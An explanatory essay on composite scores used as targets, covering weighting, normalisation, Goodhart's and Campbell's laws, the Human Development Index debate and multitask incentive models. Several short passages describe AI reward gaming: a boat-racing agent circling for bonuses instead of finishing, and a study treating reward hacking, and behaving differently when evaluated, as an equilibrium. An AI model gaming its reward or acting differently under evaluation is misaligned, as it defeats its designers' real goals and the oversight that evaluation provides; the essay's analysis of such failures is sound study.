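# Composite scores as targets: how they are gamed, and when to separate the goals inside them

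## What is a composite score, and what changes when it becomes a target?

A composite score is a single number that combines several measured criteria, called its components, usually by weighting them and adding them up. An ESG rating, for example, condenses what a rating agency knows about an organisation's environmental, social and governance record. Rankings of countries and universities work in much the same way, as do the formulas social media companies use to order posts in a feed and the summed rewards developers use to train language models.

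People build such scores because one number is easier to read than a long table. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 of them. Analysts have never agreed on whether they are a good idea. Some think a single summary number captures something real and gets the attention of the press and politicians. Others prefer a well-chosen set of separate indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. This dispute matters more once someone tries to raise the score.

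### Building the number

The main steps in building a composite score are choosing the components, putting them on a common scale, weighting them, and adding them. The OECD breaks the process into ten steps, which include filling gaps in the data and testing whether the ranking holds up under other reasonable choices.

A company that cares about worker safety and low emissions might use an automated purchasing system to pick its suppliers. It has to decide what to measure, and might choose injuries per million hours worked and tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product. These measures already leave out part of worker safety, because an injury count misses any illness that takes twenty years to appear.

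The two quantities have different units, so the system cannot add them directly. A common solution is min-max scaling, which gives the best supplier on each measure 100 and the worst 0, and places the others in proportion between them. If injury rates run from 2 to 12, a supplier with a rate of 3 gets (12 − 3) / (12 − 2) × 100 = 90 for safety. The system scales emissions the same way, so a high score means good performance on both measures.

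Then come the weights. The number by which the formula multiplies a component is its nominal weight, and here the company gives each component one half. Most composite indicators use equal weights, according to the OECD, which regards weights as value judgements whatever method produces them. Equal weighting is a judgement too. (How much a component actually moves the result, its effective weight, can be quite different.) The last step is the sum:

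S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a component's score on the common scale and each w is its nominal weight. For three suppliers the system gets this:

| Supplier | Worker safety | Low emissions | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 60 |

A and C look interchangeable in the last column, but A runs safe workplaces and pollutes heavily, while C is clean and injures its workers. B comes last by two points, although it is the only one without a very poor result. Real indices also give similar scores to very different results. In the OECD's worked version of the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure with eight indicators, Finland scores 74 and Japan 70. But Finland scores 19 on patents to Japan's 100, and 100 on enrolment in university science and engineering to Japan's 36.

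The OECD warns that a composite may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent. Transparency does not seem to be enough to prevent this. The purchasing formula is highly transparent, but a reader who knows it still cannot tell from a score of 60 that the component scores were 90 and 30.

A reaches 60 through compensation, meaning that a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another. Adding the scores allows this freely. If the system instead multiplied the two scores and took the square root, A and C would fall to about 52 and B would win with 58. Compensation would still occur, but a very low score would lower the result more. The OECD observes that countries with low scores therefore prefer sums.

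The choice of scale can matter just as much. Suppose a new supplier is added with an injury rate of 22, which becomes the new zero point for safety scores. Min-max scaling now gives A, B and C safety scores of 95, 79 and 65. Their composites become 62.5, 68.5 and 77.5, so C wins easily and A drops behind B, even though none of the three has changed anything.

Builders of new indices still start from this recipe. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) compares how efficiently organisations use AI tokens (the units of text that language models process). It begins by averaging three normalised metrics with equal weights, but keeps that version only as a diagnostic baseline. Its authors see no principled basis for fixing weights across competing objectives in advance, so for the main score they solve a separate optimisation problem for each organisation to find the weights most favourable to it.

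### Describing, rewarding, optimising

A score can be used to describe suppliers, as when a purchasing manager reads the table and learns that supplier A is safe but dirty. It can also be used to reward people, as when the company promises larger orders to any supplier that raises its composite, or ties its own managers' bonuses to the average. And it can be the objective of an algorithm that computes S for every supplier and places the order with the one that scores highest.

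These uses have different requirements. In *Why Measure Performance?*, the public-management scholar Behn lists eight of managers' purposes for measuring performance, including budgeting, motivating and learning, and argues that no single measure suits all of them. A rough composite may be good enough to start a conversation about suppliers but a bad basis for a bonus.

People also come to use a score in ways its makers did not intend. V. F. Ridgway's 1956 work on performance measurement is the usual source for this point. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, employees tend to read even a measure that managers introduce purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job. A measure meant to describe work then gradually becomes a basis for reward, without anyone having decided that it should.

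The change is more abrupt with an algorithm. The system now works on a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company wants. A manager who notices the 30 can call the supplier and ask about it, but the program counts it only as 15 points towards the total.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s, two social scientists described what happens to a measure under this kind of pressure. One was the British economist Charles Goodhart, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to target the money supply, and each had chosen the monetary aggregate that had most reliably tracked national income, and so inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, adds that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks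 had chosen as targets. It also describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart's law originally stated that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (repeated in Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*). The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is broader, because Goodhart was talking about a correlation that held while nobody was using it for control.

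Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, was more worried about people. Campbell's law is that the more heavily social decisions rely on a quantitative indicator, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect is more serious because it damages the thing measured as well as the measurement. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of it is hard to dismiss. In Chicago, officials protected the vote count with elaborate safeguards and the census with hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census until recently.

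Strathern's sentence is too strong if it means that every target fails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, distinguish three forms of the law. Every proxy differs from the true goal by some error, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the form depends on whether extreme values of the proxy come mainly from the goal or from the error.

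Suppose the company keeps only the top 1 per cent of suppliers by safety score. In the benign case, extreme scores come mainly from real differences in safety, so the group is safer and stricter selection still helps. As errors account for more of the extreme scores, the top group fills up with suppliers whose scores are badly wrong. In the weak form of this problem, pushing the score higher eventually stops improving safety. In the strong form, it makes actual safety worse. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, so they give a reason to examine the errors in a score but don't settle whether targets work in general.

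### Gaming and mis-optimisation

Both laws cover two kinds of failure that need different remedies. One is gaming, which means knowingly raising a score without a matching improvement in what it stands for. Campbell's clearest case came from Texarkana, where schools paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

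In mis-optimisation, a system raises the score as instructed, without deceit, but in doing so worsens a goal the score was meant to serve. TDWI (2026) retells an old machine-learning example of a simulated boat-racing agent that earned reward for collecting bonuses along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles collecting them and never finished the race.

An auditor could have caught the Texarkana contractors, and the threat of an audit might have stopped them. The boat case involved no false figures and nobody to deter, so the only fix was to change the objective. The purchasing system may have both problems. A supplier that leaves injuries out of its reports is gaming the score. If every report is honest and the system drops B for A, as the formula requires, that is mis-optimisation if the company wanted decent performance on both counts.

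Gaming can also be harmful when it deceives no one. Hennessy and Goodhart model a statistician who fits a scoring formula to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it, after which people inflate their inputs at some loss to themselves. The statistician can foresee the inflation and correct the formula so that its predictions are accurate again. People then no longer gain anything by inflating, but they keep doing it and bearing the loss, because the corrected formula assumes inflation and anyone who stopped would score too low.

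### What can go wrong only in a composite

A single measure fails as a target when it stops tracking its goal, but a composite can fail even if every component measures its own goal perfectly. Suppose both columns of the supplier table are exact. When the purchasing system moves an order from B to A, safety rises by 32 points, the emissions score falls by 28 and the composite goes up by 2. The total improves even though emissions, which the company also cares about, get much worse. A two-part score rises whenever w₁ times the gain on one component exceeds w₂ times the loss on the other, so with equal weights, any trade that gains more points than it loses raises the score.

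Van de Poll (2026) proposes a way to measure this in a theoretical paper, *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings*. He considers mechanisms inside organisations that help some objectives and hurt others, such as an incentive scheme or an approval rule. For each mechanism, he adds up the effects ignoring their signs (the magnitude, M), then adds them with their signs (the net direction, D), and defines conflict as 1 − |D|/M. A purchasing rule that replaces B with A has effects of +32 and −28, so M is 60, D is 4 and conflict is about 0.93, meaning that about 93 per cent of the movement cancels out.

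The paper has no data, and its formula for realised performance depends on the size of D but not its sign, so a mechanism that harmed every objective would count as a contribution. D is also an unweighted composite. The conflict figure is still useful as a warning, because it distinguishes a small change from two large changes that offset each other.

None of this makes a single measure the better target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of judging basketball players by height, which correlates with skill but does not identify the best players among the very tall. A weighted sum of height, athleticism, technique and experience is a better proxy, though Manheim calls it only a partial solution unless someone understands what causes good play. Campbell also expected that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the corruption problem.

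Ridgway was less hopeful. According to the accounting scholar Martin's summary of his paper, employees judged on several separate measures have to guess whether more effort on one task is worth less effort on another, and someone under pressure in one area can find relief by slacking in another. A composite reduces that temptation because its weights are explicit and slack anywhere lowers the score. But Ridgway reported that a composite used by the US Air Force brought tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews.

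The weights also limit his argument for composites, because they set the exchange rate between goals. A supplier that lets its emissions rise loses points, but its total score still goes up if spending the same money on safety gains it more points than it lost.

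## What do the weights in a composite score do?

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two components' nominal weights determines how many points gained on one offset a point lost on the other. If safety has a weight of 0.6 and emissions a weight of 0.4, a supplier that loses one point on safety must gain 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 points on emissions to restore its total.

The weights are rates of substitution, but most readers take a weight of 0.6 on safety to mean that safety matters more, or that it accounts for 60 per cent of the result. Many of the people who set weights think of them this way too. In budget allocation, for instance, experts distribute 100 tokens among the components, giving more to those they consider more important. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, see a paradox here, because the experts are stating importance while the formula uses their answers as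 rates of substitution.

### Exchange rates in real units

The exchange rate applies to points on the common scale, but the purchasing company cares about injuries and emissions. In its table, injury rates run from 2 to 12 per million hours, so a rise of one in the injury rate lowers a supplier's safety score by 10 points. If emissions run from 1 to 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, cutting one tonne adds 25 points to the emissions score. With equal weights, a supplier can therefore make up for 2.5 more injuries per million hours by cutting emissions by one tonne per tonne of product.

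The figure of 2.5 comes from the range of suppliers that happened to be in the table, and nobody at the company chose it. When the supplier with an injury rate of 22 joins, the range doubles and each injury takes off only 5 points. One tonne of emissions now makes up for five injuries, although the nominal weights are still one half each. Under min-max scaling, the effect of one unit of a component on the composite score is the component's weight divided by its range. A company that wants a stable trade-off between components therefore has to fix the upper and lower bounds as well as the weights.

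### Why equal weights rarely mean equal influence

Effective weight is a separate matter. Take two uncorrelated components, each with a weight of one half, and suppose that scores on the first have a standard deviation of 20 points and scores on the second a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the composite is

(0.5² × 20²) + (0.5² × 5²) = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25

so the first component supplies 100 / 106.25, or 94 per cent, of the variance. A supplier one standard deviation above average on the first component gains 10 points on the composite, but being equally far ahead of its rivals on the second gains it only 2.5. The final ranking will look much like the ranking on the first component alone. (Summed rewards in machine learning have the same problem, since the reward that varies most can dominate training.)

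Min-max scaling does not prevent this, because a single very bad performer can score zero and leave everyone else near the top with little variation between them. The usual remedy is standardisation, which subtracts the mean from each component and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, this amounts to changing the weights on the original scores from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.8, so that each component supplies half of the variance. But it then takes four points on the first component to make up for one point on the second. With these data, the company cannot have both a point-for-point exchange and equal influence on the ranking.

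Standardisation has other drawbacks. Paruolo and colleagues note that it may work badly when a few extreme values dominate a component, and that it makes scores hard to compare across years if the mean and variance shift. It also leaves the correlations between components unchanged, and these also affect how much each component influences the score.

Their example is a dean who scores faculty members on publications, teaching and administrative work, with all three components standardised and equally weighted. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the final score is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. Professors who score well on teaching usually score well on administration too, so they gain points on both. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three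 times as much as publications, although the two have equal weights.

### Measuring effective importance

Paruolo and colleagues wanted a measure that would take both variance and correlation into account. They used Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which they call the main effect:

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

Here y is the composite and xᵢ is one of its components. The numerator is the variance in the average composite score as xᵢ changes. The fraction is the share by which the composite's variance would fall, on average, if xᵢ were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, the main effect equals the squared correlation between component and composite. Often it isn't linear, so they estimated a flexible curve. In the case with standard deviations of 20 and 5, the main effect of the first component is the same 94 per cent. When components are correlated, the main effects can add up to more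 than 100 per cent, because holding one component fixed also narrows the likely range of the others.

They applied the measure to six published indices. To get one figure per index, they divided each component's nominal weight by the largest weight in the index, divided its main effect by that of a component with the largest weight, and took the widest gap between the two ratios. A gap of zero would mean that stated and effective importance match. (In the table, a pillar is a group of indicators that the builders combine before adding.)

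| Index | Stated weights | Effective importance | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Three equal components | Nearly equal | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Five equal pillars | Rule of law has more influence than the other four | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10% or 20% each | More even than the weights | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | 5% to 40% | Teacher–student ratio has under half its stated share | 0.42 |
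| Human Development Index, 2009 | 11% to 33% | All four nearly equal | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Two pillars weighted twice as heavily as the other three | One of the two heavy pillars has almost no influence | 0.91 |

(The paper's conclusions give 0.02 for the first row and 0.86 for the last, which does not affect the order.)

The 2009 Human Development Index shows how little a weight can affect a ranking. Its builders gave school enrolment a weight of one ninth and life expectancy a weight of one third, yet both had main effects of about 0.8. Countries with high enrolment also tend to have high life expectancy, literacy and incomes, so each component ranks them in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic".

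The Sustainable Society Index has the opposite problem, because some of its pillars are negatively correlated. Its Sustainable Use of Resources and Sustainable World pillars have the same nominal weight. Holding the resources pillar fixed would remove about two thirds of the variance in the index, while fixing Sustainable World would remove less than a tenth. A country's gains on Sustainable World tend to come with losses on other pillars, which cancel them in the total. The index's developers discussed the problem with the researchers, who found the 2010 edition considerably improved.

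Main effects are a good guide to what separates the countries in a ranking, but they don't reliably show what a country should do. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that a country could use them to decide where to intervene to improve its score, but that seems wrong unless the other components would rise too. A government that raised enrolment by nine points in 2009 and changed nothing else would have gained one point on the index, whatever enrolment's main effect was. Main effects also depend on which countries are in the sample. If every country reached full literacy, literacy would have a main effect of zero, but a country whose literacy later fell would still lose points.

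### Could other weights deliver the stated importance?

An obvious way to close a gap between intended and effective importance is to adjust the nominal weights. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem, and they solved it exactly for linear relationships. If negative weights are allowed, exactly one set of weights that sums to 1 produces the desired ratios of importance. If that set includes a negative weight, no set of positive weights can produce those ratios.

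An example with two components shows why this can happen. Suppose two standardised components have a correlation of 0.8, and the builder wants the second to be half as important as the first. Even if the builder gives the second component no weight, its squared correlation with the score is 0.8² = 0.64, compared with 1 for the first. To reduce its importance to half that of the first, the builder would have to give it a negative weight, and a country would then lose points for improving on something the index is meant to encourage.

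Real indices often have this problem. Of the five that Paruolo and colleagues tried (they left out the 2010 Human Development Index, which is not a sum and had little gap to close), four would have needed negative weights. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, whose builders would have had to weight resource use at 0.16 and Sustainable World at 0.41 to give these two main pillars equal influence. Those weights would look badly lopsided to anyone who read them as statements of importance, and they would make a point on Sustainable World worth about two and a half points on resource use. Where pillars pull strongly against each other, Paruolo and colleagues recommend considering whether to add them up at all.

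Builders can instead derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising correlated variables, can produce weights that make the composite vary as much as possible across countries. But these weights reflect no judgement about what matters, and they are hard to explain. The Product Market Regulation Index used this method for a time and later switched to a simpler one.

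### How far can weights move a ranking?

Visitors to the OECD Better Life Index website choose a weight from 0 to 5 for each of eleven dimensions of life, including housing, income, health and safety. The index has no official set of weights. Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, used it to find the highest rank each country could reach under the weights most favourable to it.

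For each of the 36 countries, their program searched for the weights that gave it the best possible rank, with ties counted in its favor. Where several sets of weights gave the same best rank, it picked the one with the largest lead over the next country. In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first. Poland, which was 26th with equal weights, came first with a weight of 4 on safety, 2 on education and zero on the other nine dimensions. Spain rose from 21st to first with all the weight on health and work-life balance. Germany, which was 12th with equal weights, came first only with a mix of six dimensions, and it led by only about 0.01 on a ten-point scale.

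So more than half of the countries could claim to offer the best life in the OECD under some choice of weights. The ranking still means something, though, because these best-case weights are positive for only about three dimensions on average, and few people would say that health, for example, is worth nothing to them. The method shows the most that weights can change a ranking, but not how much the ranking would change under weights that reasonable people might choose.

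Chile ranked 31st with equal weights, and no choice of weights could lift it above 21st, because it was fairly weak on everything. Mexico ranked 35th with equal weights but could reach 7th, because its life satisfaction was fairly high. Blaming the weights for a low rank is therefore mostly wrong for Chile but partly justified for Mexico.

### Giving each unit its most flattering weights

A method called "benefit of the doubt" builds this flattery into the score. The OECD's handbook lists it among the standard options. For each unit o, which may be a country or a company, the method solves a small optimisation problem:

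maximise Σ wᵢxᵢₒ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every unit j, with no negative weights

Each unit gets the weights that maximize its own score, provided that no unit would score above 1 with those weights. A score below 1 means that some other unit scores higher even with the weights that most favor the unit being scored.

Under this method, supplier A, with 90 for safety and 30 for low emissions, can put all its weight on safety and get a perfect 1. C can do the same with emissions. B has 58 on both, and its highest possible score is 58/60, or about 0.97, because any weights that raised it further would push A or C above the maximum of 1. B would need 60 on both components to match them. The method avoids the argument over weights, but it also lets a supplier with a terrible safety record give safety no weight.

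Lorenz and colleagues point out another drawback of benefit of the doubt, which is that it doesn't score countries by a common standard. Their own method also searches for favourable weights, but it applies the same weights to all countries. Under benefit of the doubt, two countries can each score 1 for entirely different reasons.

*The Token Efficiency Index* (August 2026), for example, used real data to score 39 organisations on their use of AI coding tools. It used three metrics: how much of their input comes from a cache (stored text that the model doesn't have to process again), how often they reuse what they have stored, and how small a share of their tokens goes to the most expensive third of models. Seven organisations got a perfect score, several of them by placing nearly all their weight on a single metric. The rank correlation with an equally weighted average was only 0.14, where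 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. One organisation rose from 34th to 2nd, mostly because of its excellent cache use, and another fell from 8th to 32nd.

To reduce these swings, the paper compares each organisation with 15 randomly drawn peers, repeats this 500 times and averages the results. The correlation with equal weights rises to 0.54, and the organisation that had fallen to 32nd returns to 8th. But 36 of the 39 organisations now score above 90 out of 100, so the score seems a weak way to tell efficient organisations from wasteful ones. Such high scores may please the companies that receive them, and the paper's authors work for Yasu, a firm that shows the index in its cost dashboard.

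### Arithmetic and geometric averages

All the exchange rates so far were constant, because a sum always trades the same number of points for the same number of points. With a geometric mean, the multiply-and-take-a-root formula under which supplier B won, the exchange rate changes with the scores. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, switched from one to the other in 2010. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas, with each component already scaled between fixed bounds and income on a logarithmic scale:

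H(old) = (L + S + Y) / 3

H(new) = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

Under the old formula, a gain of 0.01 on the income score made up for a loss of 0.01 on the life-expectancy score. Under the new formula, a percentage loss on one score is offset by about the same percentage gain on the other. If a country has 0.40 on life expectancy and 0.01 on income, a loss of 0.01 on life expectancy is a fall of 2.5 per cent, and a rise of about 2.5 per cent in the income score, which is less than 0.0003, makes up for it.

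*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) converts these exchange rates into money by calculating how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, the amount was $0.51, so a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the index. In the richest countries, a year of life was worth about $9,000, over 17,000 times as much, although their incomes were only 460 times Zimbabwe's. The old index had also placed a low value on life in poor countries, but the switch to a geometric mean lowered the value in all but eight of 169 countries.

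Ravallion's *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* later calculated what it would take to raise Zimbabwe's index from 0.14 to 0.24, the level of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Because the index is the cube root of the product of three component scores, raising it through one component alone means multiplying that component's score by (0.24 / 0.14)³, or about five. Life expectancy would have had to rise from 47 years to 154, or schooling to 41 years per person. For income, $240 per person would have been enough, still well below the Congolese figure.

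Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UN office that produces the index, defended the new formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Rodríguez argued that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should care more about health than it did before, but under a sum an extra year of life is worth the same however short lives have become. Rodríguez also rejected reading the index in dollars, because it measures capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to lead a life they value, and was never meant to price anything. On this view, the gap of 17,000 to 1 arises because extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country. The change also had little practical effect, since Africa's average was 62.3 per cent of the world's under the new formula, compared with 64.1 per cent under the old one.

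Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that the UN office could hardly call trade-offs irrelevant when it had changed the formula because it disliked the old ones. He agreed that a constant exchange rate was a flaw, but thought an existing alternative, the Chakravarty index, could have removed it with less objectionable results.

Ravallion's argument is stronger. The appeal to capabilities may explain the figure for Qatar, where more money changes little, but it does not explain the one for Zimbabwe. To accept that figure, one would have to believe that 52 cents a year does more for a person's opportunities than a year of life. The HIV example doesn't help either, because although Zimbabwe had the fourth-lowest life expectancy in the world, its income score was lower still, so the geometric mean shifted the emphasis from health to income.

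Normalisation is partly responsible. Zimbabwe's income was very close to the lower bound that the UN office had chosen, which Ravallion thought was too high. This put its normalised income near zero, where a tiny absolute gain is a very large percentage gain. The problem is clearer in *The Token Efficiency Index*, which also tried a geometric mean. Under min-max scaling, the worst performer on a metric gets a zero, which would make its whole score zero, so the paper replaced zeros with one billionth. An organisation that came last on one of the three metrics and first on the other two would then score 0.001 out of 1, compared with 0.67 under an ordinary average.

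*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, agrees that the Chakravarty index has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but finds its country rankings less sensible. A formula can evidently do well on trade-offs and badly on rankings.

Paruolo and colleagues also recalculated the 2010 index as a simple sum and found that the relative importance of its three components did not change. By their measure, it was the best balanced of the six indices. A check of effective weights would therefore have found no problem with the new index, even though the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe was 51 cents.

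## Why does effort go to the cheapest component?

A supplier that wants a higher composite score will spend its money where each unit buys the most points. Suppose the composite is the average of a safety score and an emissions reporting score, and the supplier has 20 units to spend. Each safety point costs 5 units, since it takes machine guards and training, while each reporting point costs only 1, since a consultant can do most of the work at a desk. The budget buys either 4 safety points, which add 2 points to the composite, or 20 reporting points, which add 10.

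A component with weight w and a cost of c per point adds w/c to the composite for each unit spent, so the supplier compares these ratios. Safety pays only if

w / 5 > (1 − w) / 1, which means w > 5/6

The purchasing company could therefore raise the weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.8, announce that safety now comes first, and change nothing. At 0.8 the budget still buys only 3.2 composite points through safety, against 4 through reporting. Once the weight passes five sixths, the whole budget goes to safety and reporting gets nothing. Experts who hand out 100 tokens by importance have no reason to think about what a point costs the supplier. (Executives whose bonuses mix easy and hard targets face the same arithmetic, and a language model trained on a sum of rewards can end up behaving as if it did.)

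The all-or-nothing jump comes from assuming that each component's price per point is constant. Usually each further point costs more, because a firm does the easy things first. Suppose the first reporting point costs 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and the fourth 4, for a total of 10. A fifth would cost 5, as much as a safety point, so with equal weights the supplier can spend its other 10 units on safety and score just as well as if it had bought the fifth reporting point. If the company raises the weight on safety to 0.6, the supplier stops after three reporting points and has 14 units left for safety. The supplier still buys the cheap points first, but they no longer use up the whole budget, and a moderate change in the weights no longer causes a large shift in spending.

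### Tasks that nobody measures

Some goals have no column in the table at all, like the slow illnesses that an injury count misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard economic model of what happens to them. An employer (the principal) hires an agent who divides effort among several tasks, t₁, t₂ and so on, at a private cost C(t). The efforts bring the employer a benefit B(t), but the employer sees only noisy measures of them. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate α for each measure, so it is in effect a composite score with money attached. The agent dislikes risk and the employer does not mind it. The best pay rates maximise

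B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where r is the agent's aversion to risk and αᵀΣα is the variance of the pay. The employer also has to accept that the agent will choose whatever efforts suit the agent best under those rates.

Their leading example is a teacher who can teach basic skills, which tests measure, or higher-order thinking, which they assume no test measures. If the tests contain no noise, the best pay rate for test results is

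α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. The fraction is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills. If both kinds of effort are worth 10 per unit and the teacher gives up half a unit of thinking for each extra unit of basic skills, the best rate is 5. If the teacher gives up a whole unit, the best rate is zero, even though the tests measure basic skills perfectly. Noise in the tests would lower a positive rate further.

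But the fraction can be negative. Teaching children to read may make it easier to teach them to think, in which case paying for test scores helps both tasks. With a fraction of minus one half, the best rate is 15, more than basic skills are worth on their own. The argument against paying teachers by test results therefore depends on whether the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's effort, which the model takes as given.

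Holmstrom and Milgrom get their sharpest result by assuming that tasks compete one for one for the agent's effort, and that the agent cares only about the total hours worked. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without these. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to put all their hours into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

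### Weaker incentives and separate jobs

The obvious remedy is to pay less for what can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why timely-completion clauses are common in commercial construction but rare in home remodelling, where quality standards are harder to specify. They concede that the clauses may also be rare in remodelling because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void them.

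The evidence from fast food is more persuasive. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no explicit incentive pay, although the stores were otherwise very similar. A franchisee owns the store and loses money if its long-term value falls, so strong rewards for current sales are less dangerous. A hired manager with the same rewards could neglect the store at the company's expense.

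Fixed pay works only if the agent does some useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that their agent is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and will divide that time as the employer asks. Many teachers and builders are probably like that, but a supplier that cares only about orders would just do less if its rewards were weaker.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI systems and quantifies this willingness. A share λ of the system's behaviour follows the evaluation, and the rest follows the designer's real goals. With diminishing returns to effort, an unmeasured quality then gets too little effort, but not necessarily none. Suppose two qualities matter equally, only one is measured, its reward matches its true value, and output grows with the square root of effort. If there are 20 units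 of effort and λ is one half, the measured quality gets 16 units and the unmeasured one gets 4, when 10 each would be best. If λ is one tenth, the split is about 11 to 9.

Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, which is true within their model, but it need not be large. Whether the split is 16 to 4 or 11 to 9 depends entirely on λ, which they propose to estimate by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

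The other remedy in the 1991 paper is to split the work between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. They find that the workers should not share any task, because both would then bear the risk of the same noisy measure. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the hardest to measure, with weak incentives and a lighter load. In a factory, this could mean a production manager with a bonus for output and a salaried physician who looks after long-term health. The manager's bonus can be large without drawing effort away from health, because the physician doesn't receive it.

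This depends on being able to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate them, since a worker on piece rates can always trade care for speed within a single task. The factory has the same problem if following the physician's advice means slowing the production line. They also assume that measurement errors are independent and that no task makes another easier.

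### When gaming and real improvement look the same

So far, effort on a measured task has counted as real effort. An evaluator often can't tell. A lower injury count may come from safer machines or from injuries that nobody wrote down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model this by placing a layer of visible features between what an agent does and the score. The agent has a budget of effort to divide among actions, and each feature is

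Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …)

where xⱼ is the effort on action j, αⱼᵢ is how strongly that action raises feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the efforts, and chooses a rule that turns the features into a score.

In the classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. The table shows how many points an hour of each activity earns, assuming for simplicity that points rise in proportion to hours.

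| One hour of | Test | Homework | Grade, 50% test | Grade, 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Cheating is the quickest way to raise the test score, and copying is the quickest way to raise the homework score, so a grade based on either alone would reward dishonesty. But studying raises both scores at once, and it raises the combined grade most per hour when the two are weighted equally. It remains at least as effective as cheating or copying as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

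Whether any suitable weights exist depends on how much time the student would need to replace studying with cheating and copying. Matching one hour of study takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in all, so studying is faster. If cheating and copying each brought 5 points an hour, the same replacement would take 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour. The student could then do better by dropping study, whatever weights the teacher chose.

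Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. A weighted sum can induce a given mix of actions exactly when the agent can't replace any combination of those actions with one that takes less total effort and keeps every feature at least as high. They also prove that if no weighted sum can induce the mix, neither can any other rule that rewards higher features. A company that switches from a weighted sum to a geometric mean may therefore shift its suppliers' effort, but it can't induce a kind of effort that no weighted sum could.

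Saying that a weight "induces" a split means only that the agent can't do better with another one. In the example with constant prices, a safety weight of exactly five sixths induces every possible split of the 20 units, because the supplier is indifferent between them. The company therefore shouldn't rely on the supplier choosing the split it wants.

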